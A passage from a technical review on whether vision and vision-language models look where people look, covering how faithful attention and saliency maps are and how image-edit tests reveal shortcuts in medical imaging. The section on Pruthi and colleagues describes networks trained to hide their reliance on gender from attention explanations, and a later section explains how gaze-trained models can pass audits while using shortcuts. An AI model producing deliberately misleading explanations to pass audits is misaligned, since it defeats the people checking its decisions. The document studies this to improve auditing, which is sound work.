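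The model resembled people in how often it looked at each kind of thing. It was closer to people on this measure than DeepGaze, a network trained on human gaze, but DeepGaze better predicted the exact locations where people looked. The category of relevant objects also favoured the model, because an object counted as relevant if deleting it changed a vision-language model's description, and the reward depended on similar descriptions. However, people also looked at these objects more than at irrelevant ones, which is independent support for the category.

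The model still differed clearly from people, looking mostly at bodies while they looked mostly at faces. Adding a reward for identifying a person's age, gender and emotion made the model look at people more, but it still looked at faces less than people do. Murlidaran and colleagues suggest that the small vision-language model is poor at processing faces, and that their blur omits crowding, the difficulty of recognizing an object in peripheral vision when others surround it.

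### Five causes of disagreement

When a model's map and human gaze disagree, the model may be using a shortcut. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2026) used 1,360 photographs to test whether models can tell what a person is looking at. The models relied mainly on the direction of the head rather than the eyes, a shortcut that fails when someone looks sideways without turning their head.

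A model that looks at different things than people do may be using different but valid evidence. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) describes a model that correctly identified a clay tennis court. The human attention map from VQA-HAT highlighted the player, while the model's map highlighted the orange surface and white lines, which are better evidence of the court type.

People and models may also look at different things because the people could not see the evidence. In *HumanVQA*, the strongest models correctly answered some questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. About three-quarters of these questions came from three benchmarks that supplied only 30% of all the questions. Kang and colleagues suspect that some targets were too small to see on the screen. On V\*, one of the three benchmarks, people scored 60.6%, when guessing would give 50%.

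People may also have used evidence without fixating it, as radiologists do when they notice a nodule several degrees from where they are looking. The tennis court may be a similar case, since the VQA-HAT workers started with a blurred photograph and would have been able to see a large orange surface without sharpening it.

Finally, the model's map may be wrong. Shen applied several mapping methods to one model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, and compared the maps with VQA-HAT. The rank correlation was 0.015 for raw attention weights, 0.020 for Grad-CAM and 0.250 for Shen's own method, GLIMPSE. Another method scored −0.153 when it used all the model's layers and 0.171 when it used only the last 12. An auditor's conclusion about whether this model looks where people do could therefore depend on the method.

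Shen argues that the negative correlation (−0.20) in an earlier study came from a poor map rather than from the model, although that study used a different model. GLIMPSE's higher score does not prove that its map is right either, because Shen reports the settings that scored best. In a separate, more useful test, removing the places that people had sharpened lowered the model's confidence slightly more than removing the places GLIMPSE marked. The model apparently relied on the places people chose more than even the best map showed.

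Each cause predicts a different result when someone changes the image or the viewing conditions:

| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Changing the cue changes the model's answer when the correct answer stays the same |
| Different valid cue | Changing the cue changes the correct answer, and the model's answer follows |
| Human limits | People use the place once they can enlarge it or look for longer |
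| Evidence seen without fixating | Hiding the place while people look elsewhere makes them less accurate |
| Faulty map | Changing the highlighted place hardly affects the model's answer, but changing another place does |

An auditor could change the tennis court from clay to grass. The correct answer would change, and a model that relies on the surface should change its answer too. The auditor could also compare photographs of people in which the head turns but the eyes stay on the same object. The correct answer would stay the same, so a model that changes its answer is using head direction as a shortcut.

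Checking the model's map first makes sense because the other explanations of the model's behaviour assume that the map is roughly right. The last two human explanations require new recordings of people, ideally with a display that changes as their eyes move. More than one cause can apply at once. For example, a model might use a hospital's stamp as a shortcut while the radiologist takes in the relevant part of the lung without fixating on it, and both maps would then miss that part of the lung.

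### Whether models should look like people

Lin and colleagues argue that human-like looking would improve question answering and image captions, and would help in driving and in tools for people with poor sight. Part of their evidence is that Qwen2-VL beat MiniCPM-V on their benchmark and on some other perception tests, but not in mathematics. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that human-like looking caused the advantage. Fel and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they changed the training and improved both accuracy and the match with people.

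Pan and colleagues make a different argument, that people can inspect a model's sequence of glimpses to see which evidence it selected. This is an advantage of a model like EVA, which gets sharp input only from the places it selects. But the advantage comes from that restriction, and would remain if the model selected places no person would look at. A human-like sequence may be easier to follow, but an unusual one is often more useful to an auditor because it can reveal a shortcut.

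The argument against training models to imitate human gaze is that gaze reflects the limits of the eye as well as the task. Murlidaran's model looked at text less when its blur was much weaker or stronger than a person's. A model that can read a sign anywhere in the image doesn't need to look at it first, so training it to do so teaches it to work around a limit it doesn't have.

Requiring a model to look where people look makes sense when its job is to predict people or communicate with them. For example, a car that warns its driver only about hazards the driver has probably missed needs a good model of where drivers look. But the system that detects those hazards should not share the driver's looking habits, because it has to notice the cyclist the driver overlooked.

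## Whether a map that matches gaze explains a decision

A model's pneumonia diagnosis is easier to believe when the heatmap beside it covers the cloudy part of the lung. The heatmap is plausible if people find it a sensible explanation of the decision, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the decision. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) describes a plausible explanation as one that resembles human reasoning, and warns that attention maps are not guaranteed to be either plausible or faithful.

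Agreement with gaze measures how plausible a map is. Shen, who scored the GLIMPSE maps against human attention, cautions that a good match does not guarantee that a map is faithful to how the model reached its decision. A map that is only plausible can still help a radiologist find and check a suspicious area. An auditor needs a faithful map, because a map that is only plausible would hide the fact that a diagnosis came from a shortcut.

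### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known argument about faithfulness concerns models that read text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. The networks read each text with an LSTM and then computed an attention weight for every word. Jain and Wallace compared these weights with the effect of removing each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two rankings are identical. The correlation averaged about 0.3 for film reviews and at most 0.14 for telling baseball posts from hockey posts.

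Attention weights also correlated weakly with gradients, at 0.37 for an LSTM on film reviews. The correlation was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. An LSTM mixes information between words before the network computes attention, so a large weight on one word may reflect information from other words. Vision transformers also mix information between image patches.

Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would have led to the same prediction. To see why such weights exist, suppose a simple network scores an image by multiplying each patch's attention weight by that patch's evidence for a disease and adding the results. If the evidence in four patches is 3, 1, 2 and 2, the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) give a score of 2.3. The weights (0.3, 0, 0, 0.7) also give 2.3, although most of the attention is now on the fourth patch, which had a weight of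 0 before.

In one negative film review, the original attention weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the prediction stayed the same. Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for many texts in most of their datasets. The main exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital notes. When a patient had the disease, a few words usually indicated it, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

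Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights prove less than they seem to. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. The film reviews also averaged 179 words, and many combinations of 179 weights will give the same single score. Attention might therefore offer one explanation of a decision even if others exist.

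"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed stricter tests. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights to check whether the network needs attention. A network that sorted news articles did almost as well with equal weights (an F1 score of 0.960) as with learned ones (0.964), so that task can't show whether attention explains anything. Another test retrains the network from different random starts to see how much the weights vary from that change alone.

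A third test trains a whole network to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. This worked. On film reviews, such a network scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention was very different. However, the new weights were less useful elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave various weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation:

| Source of the weights | Film reviews (F1) | Diabetes (F1) |
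|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights therefore carried information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They also concede that, for some tasks, another network can give the same answers with different attention, which is a problem for anyone who treats attention as the one faithful explanation. This concession matters more for a gaze audit than the rest of the dispute, because only one of two such networks might match human gaze, and the match alone can't show that it uses better evidence.

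In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained networks to put little attention on words they relied on. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. The networks put almost no attention on words such as "she" and "Mr." but kept an accuracy of about 96%, which they could not have reached without those words.

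Three graduate students then read biographies with the most-attended words highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the network with ordinary attention and none from the network with manipulated attention, although both networks relied on gender. Pruthi and colleagues argue that any insight from attention weights depends on knowing what the network was trained to do, and this applies to networks trained on gaze.

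### Attribution maps that ignore the model

Attribution maps can be unfaithful in a simpler way, by depending little on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backprop, which drops negative signals as it traces the output back to the image, produced nearly the same maps as before, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM.

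In a second test, the team trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing about what makes a handwritten 0 a 0. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and the maps looked strikingly similar. This is a particular danger for gaze audits because people look at objects, which have edges. A method that mostly traces edges could therefore give a useless network a good gaze score, as the edge map's results in the captioning audit by Christian and colleagues suggest.

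Judging maps by eye doesn't catch the problem. With integrated gradients, another common method, a bird's outline remained visible after the team randomized several blocks of the network, even though the signs of the values no longer matched the original map. An auditor can run the weight test on any model whose weights are available, and should do so before comparing its maps with gaze. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, and Grad-CAM, which passes, can still mark the wrong place.

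### Attention in vision-language models

The early dispute concerned small text networks, but recent vision-language models have similar problems. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined ten models in which a few image tokens (the model's units for parts of the image) absorb much of the attention whatever the question is. Moving this attention off the image left the answers unchanged. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that, across four models and 1,800 questions, attention concentrates disproportionately along the image border, where people seldom look. Low agreement with gaze may therefore be weak evidence of what such a model used to reach its answer.

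*AnswerMap* (2026) tested attention by dividing each image into 64 squares, greying out the eight with the highest attention values and counting how many of the model's correct answers changed. It also introduced a new map, made by showing the model one horizontal or vertical strip of the image at a time and asking whether the strip contains what the question is about. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

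| Map used to choose the squares | Answers changed, questions about text in images | Answers changed, questions about objects |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one square at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based map (T-MM) | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention weights, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random squares | 8.2% | 4.5% |

*AnswerMap* says that attention fails this test. That is right for objects but too harsh for text, where removing the most-attended squares changed more than twice as many answers as removing random ones. Attention also did better in the larger model on a test of whether each map was high where the model itself pointed, with an AUC of 0.634 in the 8B model and 0.38 in the 4B model. *AnswerMap* also cites Song and colleagues (2026), who found that the faithfulness of attention varied from one input to another, so a single score for a model can hide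 images on which its map is misleading.

Attention to the right place doesn't show that the model used the information there correctly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes models that attend to the relevant evidence and still answer wrongly. In examples from *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), attention falls on the correct object, but the model's text gives that object the wrong attribute.

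*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how attention relates to accuracy in three older models with three to seven billion parameters. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation between answering correctly and whether attention formed one compact area or several scattered ones was 0.001. Yet hiding the most-attended 30% of image patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another. Hiding any 30% of an image would probably do some harm, but the results fit the view that models depend on the places they attend to, even though a compact attention map does not indicate a correct answer.

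Some attention is much more faithful. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a separate component for finding relevant regions. Accuracy on the V\* benchmark fell from 83.8% to 36.5% when the regions this component attended to were hidden, but only to 77.7% when the same number of random regions were hidden. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identifies a small group of attention heads that direct a model to the object a phrase describes. In the paper's examples, switching these heads off made the model draw its bounding box in the wrong place.

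These results rule out the claim that attention explains nothing, but they don't justify an auditor picking whichever head best matches gaze. In both papers, the evidence that the attention mattered came from altering the model or the image.

### Better diagnoses without better maps

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that teaching a model to look in the right place mostly did not improve its maps and its diagnoses together. They had expected it to do so if the model generalized poorly because it looked in the wrong place. They used masks marking the relevant part of each image rather than gaze, but their experiment is still relevant to gaze supervision because a mask is a cleaner version of the same instruction.

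The researchers built two sets of chest X-rays with deliberate confounders. In the set for enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 10% from the American NIH collection. The test data reversed these shares, so a network that used the hospital as a cue would do well in training and badly in the test. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differed visibly.

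For pneumonia, the confounder was whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. Again, 90% of the sick patients in the training set were X-rayed in the same direction, and the test set reversed the pattern.

The team compared an ordinary network with five ways of using the masks:

- "Masked" trains on images in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled.
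- ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal response to the original image and its response to the masked one.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these two responses apart, and trains the main network to prevent it.
- GradMask penalizes sensitivity to pixels outside the mask.
- RRR is the similar penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons*.

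The table shows averages over ten training runs. Overlap (IoU) compares the mask with the highest-valued pixels in the network's map. The range covers maps made from plain gradients, from integrated gradients and by hiding parts of the image.

| Training | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33–0.41 | 0.20 | 0.05–0.10 |
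| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04–0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.68 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32–0.40 | 0.62 | 0.05–0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50–0.57 | 0.49 | 0.08–0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33–0.43 | 0.21 | 0.05–0.11 |

The ordinary pneumonia network scored far below chance because its shortcut pointed to the wrong answer in the test. Without the confounders, ordinary networks scored 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia.

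For enlarged hearts, training on masked images gave the highest AUC, but its maps got better by one method and worse by the other two. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its maps got worse by all three methods. (The paper's text mentions a small improvement in these maps, but its table shows a decline.) GradMask produced the best pneumonia maps, but its network did no better than guessing. An auditor who chose between the pneumonia networks by their maps would have picked GradMask over ActDiff.

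Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not be confined to one part of the image. A mask can't remove a cue that is also present inside it. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a chest X-ray reveal which hospital it came from, so a network could look only at the heart and lungs, and produce an excellent-looking map, while still relying on cues that identify the hospital.

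Several details weaken the experiment. The pneumonia maps were poor under every method, so the declines are differences between small numbers, such as 0.05 and 0.02. The team also chose the settings on validation data in which the confounder was reversed, which requires data collected under different conditions. When the validation data had the same confounder as the training data and the penalties had a fixed weight, most of the pneumonia gains vanished. ActDiff then scored 0.33 and the ordinary network 0.37. For enlarged hearts, the masked network still led, 0.78 to 0.64.

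It is also doubtful that the masks produced ActDiff's pneumonia result. In a wider search for settings, the method scored 0.71 with a penalty weight of about one trillionth. Viviano and colleagues suspect that even a tiny penalty has a strong effect on this data, but a weight that small should have almost none. Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which in the main experiment was about 240 times lower for ActDiff than for the ordinary network, although the search for the ordinary network's settings had covered equally low rates.

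If the masks had little to do with the gain, the experiment is weaker evidence about whether masks help. It is still a reason to be cautious about maps, because they didn't reveal that the pneumonia network had become much better on reversed data.

### Auditing a model with the measure it trained on

Gaze supervision weakens a later gaze audit because it makes a match likely whether or not the model relies on the right evidence. Suppose an auditor considers it equally likely that a model uses the right evidence or a shortcut. Suppose also that, without gaze training, the maps of 80% of the models that use the right evidence match gaze, and so do the maps of 30% of those that use a shortcut. A match then raises the auditor's confidence in the model from 50% to

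0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%.

Gaze training pushes both kinds of model towards a match. If the rates become 95% and 90%, a match raises the auditor's confidence only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 51%.

These rates are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. A match is evidence only to the extent that a model using a shortcut would not have produced one.

A network can easily match gaze while still using a shortcut. Suppose an image is divided into four patches, with a hospital's stamp in the fourth, and the training penalty applies to attention in the last layer. An earlier layer can copy information about the stamp into the first patch. The last layer can then match the gaze target (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) exactly, with no weight on the fourth patch, while the diagnosis still depends on the stamp. Nobody has to intend this, unlike in the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues. Training lowers the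 penalty in whatever way loses the least accuracy, and the network loses none by keeping a useful shortcut.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) shows how easily training can improve the audit score. Tuning a vision transformer on human fixations raised its agreement with gaze on all five measures, above both the original model and a version tuned on shuffled gaze. The comparison with shuffled gaze confirms that the model learned where people look in particular images. But a network such as DeepGaze II also predicts where people look, and that network makes no other decision that its map could explain. The gains were also largest on images where people's gaze agreed least, and gaze is the weakest guide to the evidence in those images.

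Testing on new images, as the CoGaze team did, shows that the model didn't just memorize the gaze maps. But this doesn't restore the audit's value, because a model can learn to produce human-like maps in general and still base its diagnosis on something else. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing human gaze with three types of network that never trained on it, and describes any agreement as "an emergent property of the representation" rather than a result of supervision. Even then, agreement can come from centre bias or from a map that traces edges.

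### Replies in favour of trained maps

The best reply is that training a map can make it more faithful as well as more plausible. *CAMAL* (2026) trains a model's attention to match outlines of the relevant object, then removes or inserts the most-attended regions and measures the change in the model's confidence. Its attention identified influential regions better than an earlier supervised method or a model without attention supervision did. Outlines are more precise than gaze, so gaze might not work as well. The evidence for faithfulness also came from changing the image, a quantitative test that *CAMAL* notes was missing from recent work on attention supervision.

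The results for enlarged hearts also support trained maps. ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the overlap with the mask. ActDiff's penalty doesn't involve a map, yet overlap rose from 0.41 to 0.62 for maps made by hiding parts of the image. A measure kept out of training gives an auditor better evidence than the measure used in training, although training can improve related measures together.

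Viviano and colleagues also found a case in which better maps went with better generalization. They trained networks to tell whether a simple generated image contained one cross or two. In the training images, a small box was in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. The test images swapped the corners. An ordinary network relied on the box and got an AUC of 0. Across training runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses did better in the test.

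This shortcut was in a fixed place, well away from the real evidence, so when the map moved off the shortcut, the network had usually stopped using it. Maps should be most useful for finding shortcuts like this, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, and least useful for cues spread over the whole image. Even with the crosses, the network trained on masked images did not use the box when classifying, but its map still highlighted the box.

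A developer could also argue that gaze training makes good reliance more likely to begin with. If it raised the auditor's starting confidence from 50% to 70%, the auditor might well trust the gaze-trained model about as much as a model without gaze training that had passed the audit. But with match rates of 95% and 90%, a match would raise that confidence only from 70% to 71%. Nearly all of the trust would rest on the assumption that gaze training works. The map can't confirm that assumption, and results with random maps cast doubt on it for question answering.

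A mismatch is more informative than a match here. With the same rates, 5% of the models that use the right evidence and 10% of those that use a shortcut would fail to match gaze. A mismatch would therefore lower the auditor's confidence that the model uses the right evidence from 70% to about 54%. So a gaze audit can still give some warning that a gaze-trained model uses a shortcut, even though passing the audit means very little.

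## Testing reliance by changing the image

An auditor doesn't need a model map to test whether a model relies on the evidence an expert looked at. The gaze recording shows which regions to alter, and the change in the model's output measures its reliance on them. *Seeing with Humans* (2016) describes an early version of this idea, in which researchers hid everything in a photograph except the parts people had fixated on and measured how well a network still recognized the contents.

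For a medical image, the test has six steps:

1. Select the regions the expert fixated, with a margin for the eye tracker's error. Use readings in which the expert also reported the finding, because people can look at something without noticing it.
2. Select unfixated regions of the same size. Include any suspected shortcut, such as a chest drain, and several random places in similar tissue.
3. Alter one region at a time by blurring it, filling it in to match its surroundings (inpainting) or swapping in the same region from another patient.
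4. Run the model on each altered image and record the change in its output.
5. Compare each change with the average change for the random regions.
6. Repeat the test on images where the suspected shortcut is absent or points to the wrong answer.

A single reading may not be enough to select the regions. *GazeRIB* (2026) shows nine masks from separate recording sessions with the same radiologist, and they vary noticeably.

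Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax and a chest drain, and the radiologist fixated on the edge of the lung but not the drain. The table gives invented scores for a model that reads the same X-ray. It also gives the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which show changes near 0 and 1 more clearly than probabilities do.

| Image | Pneumothorax score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 2.20 |
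| Random regions altered (average) | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Fixated lung edge altered | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Unfixated chest drain removed | 0.40 | −0.41 |

The model relies mainly on the drain, even if its heatmap covers the lung edge exactly. Removing the drain should have changed the score little, because the X-ray still shows the pneumothorax. Altering the lung edge should have lowered the score sharply if the change erased the only visible sign of the disease.

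Recording the score matters because a model can keep the same answer while its support for that answer falls. *When Evidence Vanishes* (Lan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures this support as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. For a yes-or-no question, this difference is the log-odds of the correct answer.

In one study, researchers trained a small model to answer questions about retinal images by copying a larger model. Hiding the relevant area of an image lowered the small model's support for the answer by 0.786 more than hiding a random area of the same size. When the researchers also trained the model to lower its support when the relevant area was hidden, the difference rose to 2.023. The two versions' accuracy on the original images differed by only 0.11 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the change.

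### Chest drains and COVID-19 markers

The drain in the example is a real shortcut. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues discovered it by having a radiologist review a network's mistakes (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). Many of the pneumothoraces the network missed were in patients without a drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, so the AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients doctors had already treated. The network did much worse on cases without drains, where a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

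This comparison involves different patients, and a pneumothorax that needs a drain may also be larger and easier to see. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reduces this problem by comparing only small pneumothoraces. Simple classifiers built on the models' existing features mostly did well when a drain was present, but none did better than guessing when it was absent. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a drain raised networks' confidence in a pneumothorax even in patients without a pneumothorax, which size cannot explain.

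Removing the drain from the same X-ray would isolate its effect. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) presents an image generator that adds or removes a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker, while keeping most of the image unchanged.

For the final step, an auditor needs X-rays known to show drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses drain labels for part of SIIM-ACR, the collection for which Saab and colleagues recorded gaze. An auditor could run the whole test on the SIIM-ACR images that have both gaze data and drain labels.

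Studies of COVID-19 detection are a more complete example of testing a shortcut by editing images. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, as many developers had done in 2020. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label. The letters that mark the left or right side of the body differed in style between the sources, and heatmaps often highlighted them.

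The researchers then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker in the style of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one in the style of the negative images lowered them. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

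Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut, so some of the performance the networks kept there could also have come from shortcuts. Networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in the new images, and either can be associated with the diagnosis at more than one hospital.

### Removing the image or the lesion

The simplest test for a vision-language model is to remove the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that a model ranked first on a standard benchmark of questions about chest X-rays without receiving any X-rays. Other benchmarks depend more on the image. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing the images with blank ones lowered the accuracy of five models by roughly 25%.

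This test can show that a model uses the image, but not which part. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore swapped each X-ray for one from another patient. When the new X-ray had the opposite label, the four systems that used the image kept about half of their originally correct answers. When the new X-ray had the same label, they changed 18% to 26% of those answers, so some changes were unrelated to the finding in question.

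To test reliance on specific regions, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area a radiologist had marked. For comparison, they blacked out an area of the same size in a corner, or in a matching part of the body, usually on the other side of the chest. The table shows how many originally correct answers changed. RAD-DINO is an image classifier that receives no text.

| Model | Marked area hidden | Corner hidden | Matching area hidden |
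|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

The corner is a weak comparison because it rarely contains anything relevant to the diagnosis. Hiding the marked area changed Qwen's answers only four percentage points more often than hiding a matching area did. An auditor who uses gaze should likewise choose random regions from similar tissue rather than the black background.

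A black rectangle also doesn't show what the patient would look like without the disease. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used inpainting to replace lesions with plausible tissue. They worked with colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. For each erased lesion, they made a control image by inpainting a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion intact. They then calculated

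gap = P(model denies the finding | lesion erased) − P(model denies the finding | control edit),

where declining to decide and referring the case also counts as a denial. The gap is 1 for a model that responds perfectly to the lesion. It is 0 for one that always gives the same answer or that denies the finding whenever it detects an edit.

Nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images with lesions. After the lesions were erased, the models still reported a finding in 41% to 62% of the images, and their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. None reported a finding when given a plain grey image. The models were therefore using the image, but something other than the erased area was often enough to produce a positive answer.

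Incomplete erasure explains part of this result. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, saw the finding in 16 of 36 images with erased lesions. On the 20 images they accepted as free of it, the nine models together still reported it 43% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide (32% to 56%) because there were so few images, but even 32% is too high for a model that is supposed to respond to the lesion.

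### Unnatural edits

A model may respond to the edit itself rather than to the missing evidence. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, hid patches of breast MRI scans in the order a heatmap ranked them and tracked the model's confidence. A lower average confidence means the heatmap was better at identifying influential patches. With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, so the heatmap seemed barely better than chance. When they instead blocked the patches inside the transformer, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512. The black patches were far outside the range of normal scans, and covering almost any part of the image with them disrupted the model.

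Matched control edits can detect this problem. *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* (2026) describes how researchers inserted artificial pneumothoraces into CT scans and also made sham edits that added noise but no air. The sham edits alone raised MedGemma 1.5's pneumothorax scores, so without this control the model would have seemed to recognize the disease.

Training on edited images can also make the test less informative. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions and control edits. In the test, it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. It also did well on images edited with two tools it had not trained on, so it had learned more than the traces left by one tool.

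But the improvement did not carry over to unedited colonoscopy images. Gurram and colleagues paired frames that showed a polyp with frames from the same video that didn't. On these pairs, MedScope-4B had the same gap as the model it was built from, 0.243. Adding unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays to its training data raised the gap to 0.534. Results on edited images therefore need checking on unedited ones, especially if the model was trained on similar edits.

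### Redundant evidence

Altering one region at a time can underestimate reliance when several regions support the same answer. In the chest-drain example, altering the lung edge lowered the score by only 0.05 while the drain was visible. If removing the drain and altering the lung edge together lowers the score to 0.10, then altering the lung edge lowers it by 0.30 once the drain is gone, from 0.40 to 0.10. The model can use the lung edge, but relies on it very little when the drain is visible.

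The occlusion results of Lotfinia and colleagues may include some cases like this, because the test hid only one area even when a radiologist had marked several for the same finding. On cases with a single marked area, 37.6% of Gemma's correct answers changed instead of 29.8%, as expected if the areas left visible in the other cases had supported its answers. But Qwen's share was lower on single-area cases, at 13.3% instead of 17.5%, so redundancy does not explain the results for every model.

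An auditor can check for redundancy by altering all the fixated regions together, then all the suspected shortcuts, and then both. The auditor must also enlarge the comparison regions by the same amount, because larger edits do more damage anywhere in the image.

### Confounders inside the fixated region

A model can rely on the right region and still use the wrong feature. Viviano and colleagues raised this possibility for chest X-rays. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) found a likely case in retinal photographs. To diagnose glaucoma, doctors compare the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup-shaped hollow inside it. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease.

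Networks trained on images that showed only the disc scored an AUC of 0.78. Slightly enlarging the visible area in the glaucoma images raised the AUC to 1.00, although the patients' eyes had not changed. The enlargement also uncovered some surrounding retina, so size may not fully explain the increase, but the result is hard to reconcile with a network that measures the cup.

A doctor's gaze would also fall on the disc, and blurring the disc would probably lower such a network's score. The region test would then seem to show that the network uses the right evidence. An auditor could separate the two features by changing the size of the cup while keeping the disc the same, then changing the disc while keeping the cup-to-disc ratio the same.

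### Cues spread over the whole image

Some shortcuts, such as the characteristic contrast or noise pattern a scanner can leave, extend across the whole image, so altering any one region removes little of them. If neither altering the fixated regions nor altering the unfixated ones has much effect on a confident answer, the model may be relying on a shortcut of this kind or on redundant evidence.

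Sourget and colleagues found signs of such cues by blacking out the lungs in chest X-rays. Networks trained on whole images diagnosed all five conditions better from images without the lungs than from images with only the lungs. A radiology resident identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present in a sample of the images without lungs. The networks may have used body parts near the lungs, medical devices or image noise, but masking the lungs can't show which.

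An auditor testing for a global cue has to change the whole image while preserving the disease. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes such a test for view, the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient. Researchers used an image generator to change the view, then compared the network's predictions on the original, the changed image and a control image. For networks trained on biased data, AUC fell towards chance on the changed images and declined more gradually on the originals.

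Contrast and noise need similar tests, such as adjusting images from one scanner to resemble those from another. Sorting test images by hospital records may not reveal a model's reliance on them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that clinical logs often omit such differences in the image signal.

### Combining reliance with gaze agreement

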